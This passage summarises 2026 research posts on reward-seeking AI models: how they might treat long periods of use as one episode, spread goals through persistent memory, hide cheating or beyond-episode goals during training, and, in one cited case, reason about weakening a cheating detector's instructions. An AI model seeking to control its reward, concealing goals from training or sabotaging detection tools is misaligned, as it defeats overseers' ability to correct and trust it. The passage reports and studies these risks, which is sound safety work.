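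Other systems keep memory by design or let agents create it. An agent in *Hyperagents* (2026) built a store of timestamped notes for later generations without being explicitly told to. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) warns that an ambitious goal might need to arise only once, by chance, and could then spread through persistent memory or shared context, even if training never rewarded it.

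### How far might a language model look ahead?

A model that tries to maximise reward could also define an episode differently from its developers. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) defines an episode as the set of actions that share a reward, which needn't match a single conversation. For example, if developers ask a model to confess any cheating and reward the confession separately, the work and the confession are different episodes. A model that treats its whole period of use as one episode would have far more time to gain control of its reward than one that expects a reward after each short task.

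*Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode* discusses whether a model that cares about its reward in the current episode would also care about rewards in other episodes. It might, because its training text usually describes all copies of a model as one AI. If episodes affect one another, training can discourage it from caring about other episodes. For example, a model that hides its cheating to protect future rewards would score badly if it were graded on confessing.

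Strict isolation between episodes removes a model's opportunities to help later episodes, but this means training cannot penalise the model for trying. A model could also learn to hide a goal that extends beyond the episode until training is over.

The post gives a 55% probability that near-future reward-seeking models will care only about the current episode, 25% that they will care about later episodes and protect that goal during training, and 20% that they will care about later episodes without protecting the goal. These are one writer's tentative guesses, and the post describes the experimental evidence as weak. Its main example is a model that researchers had trained to cheat. When they asked it to write instructions for a cheating detector, it reasoned about how to weaken them, even though nobody would use the detector on that episode.
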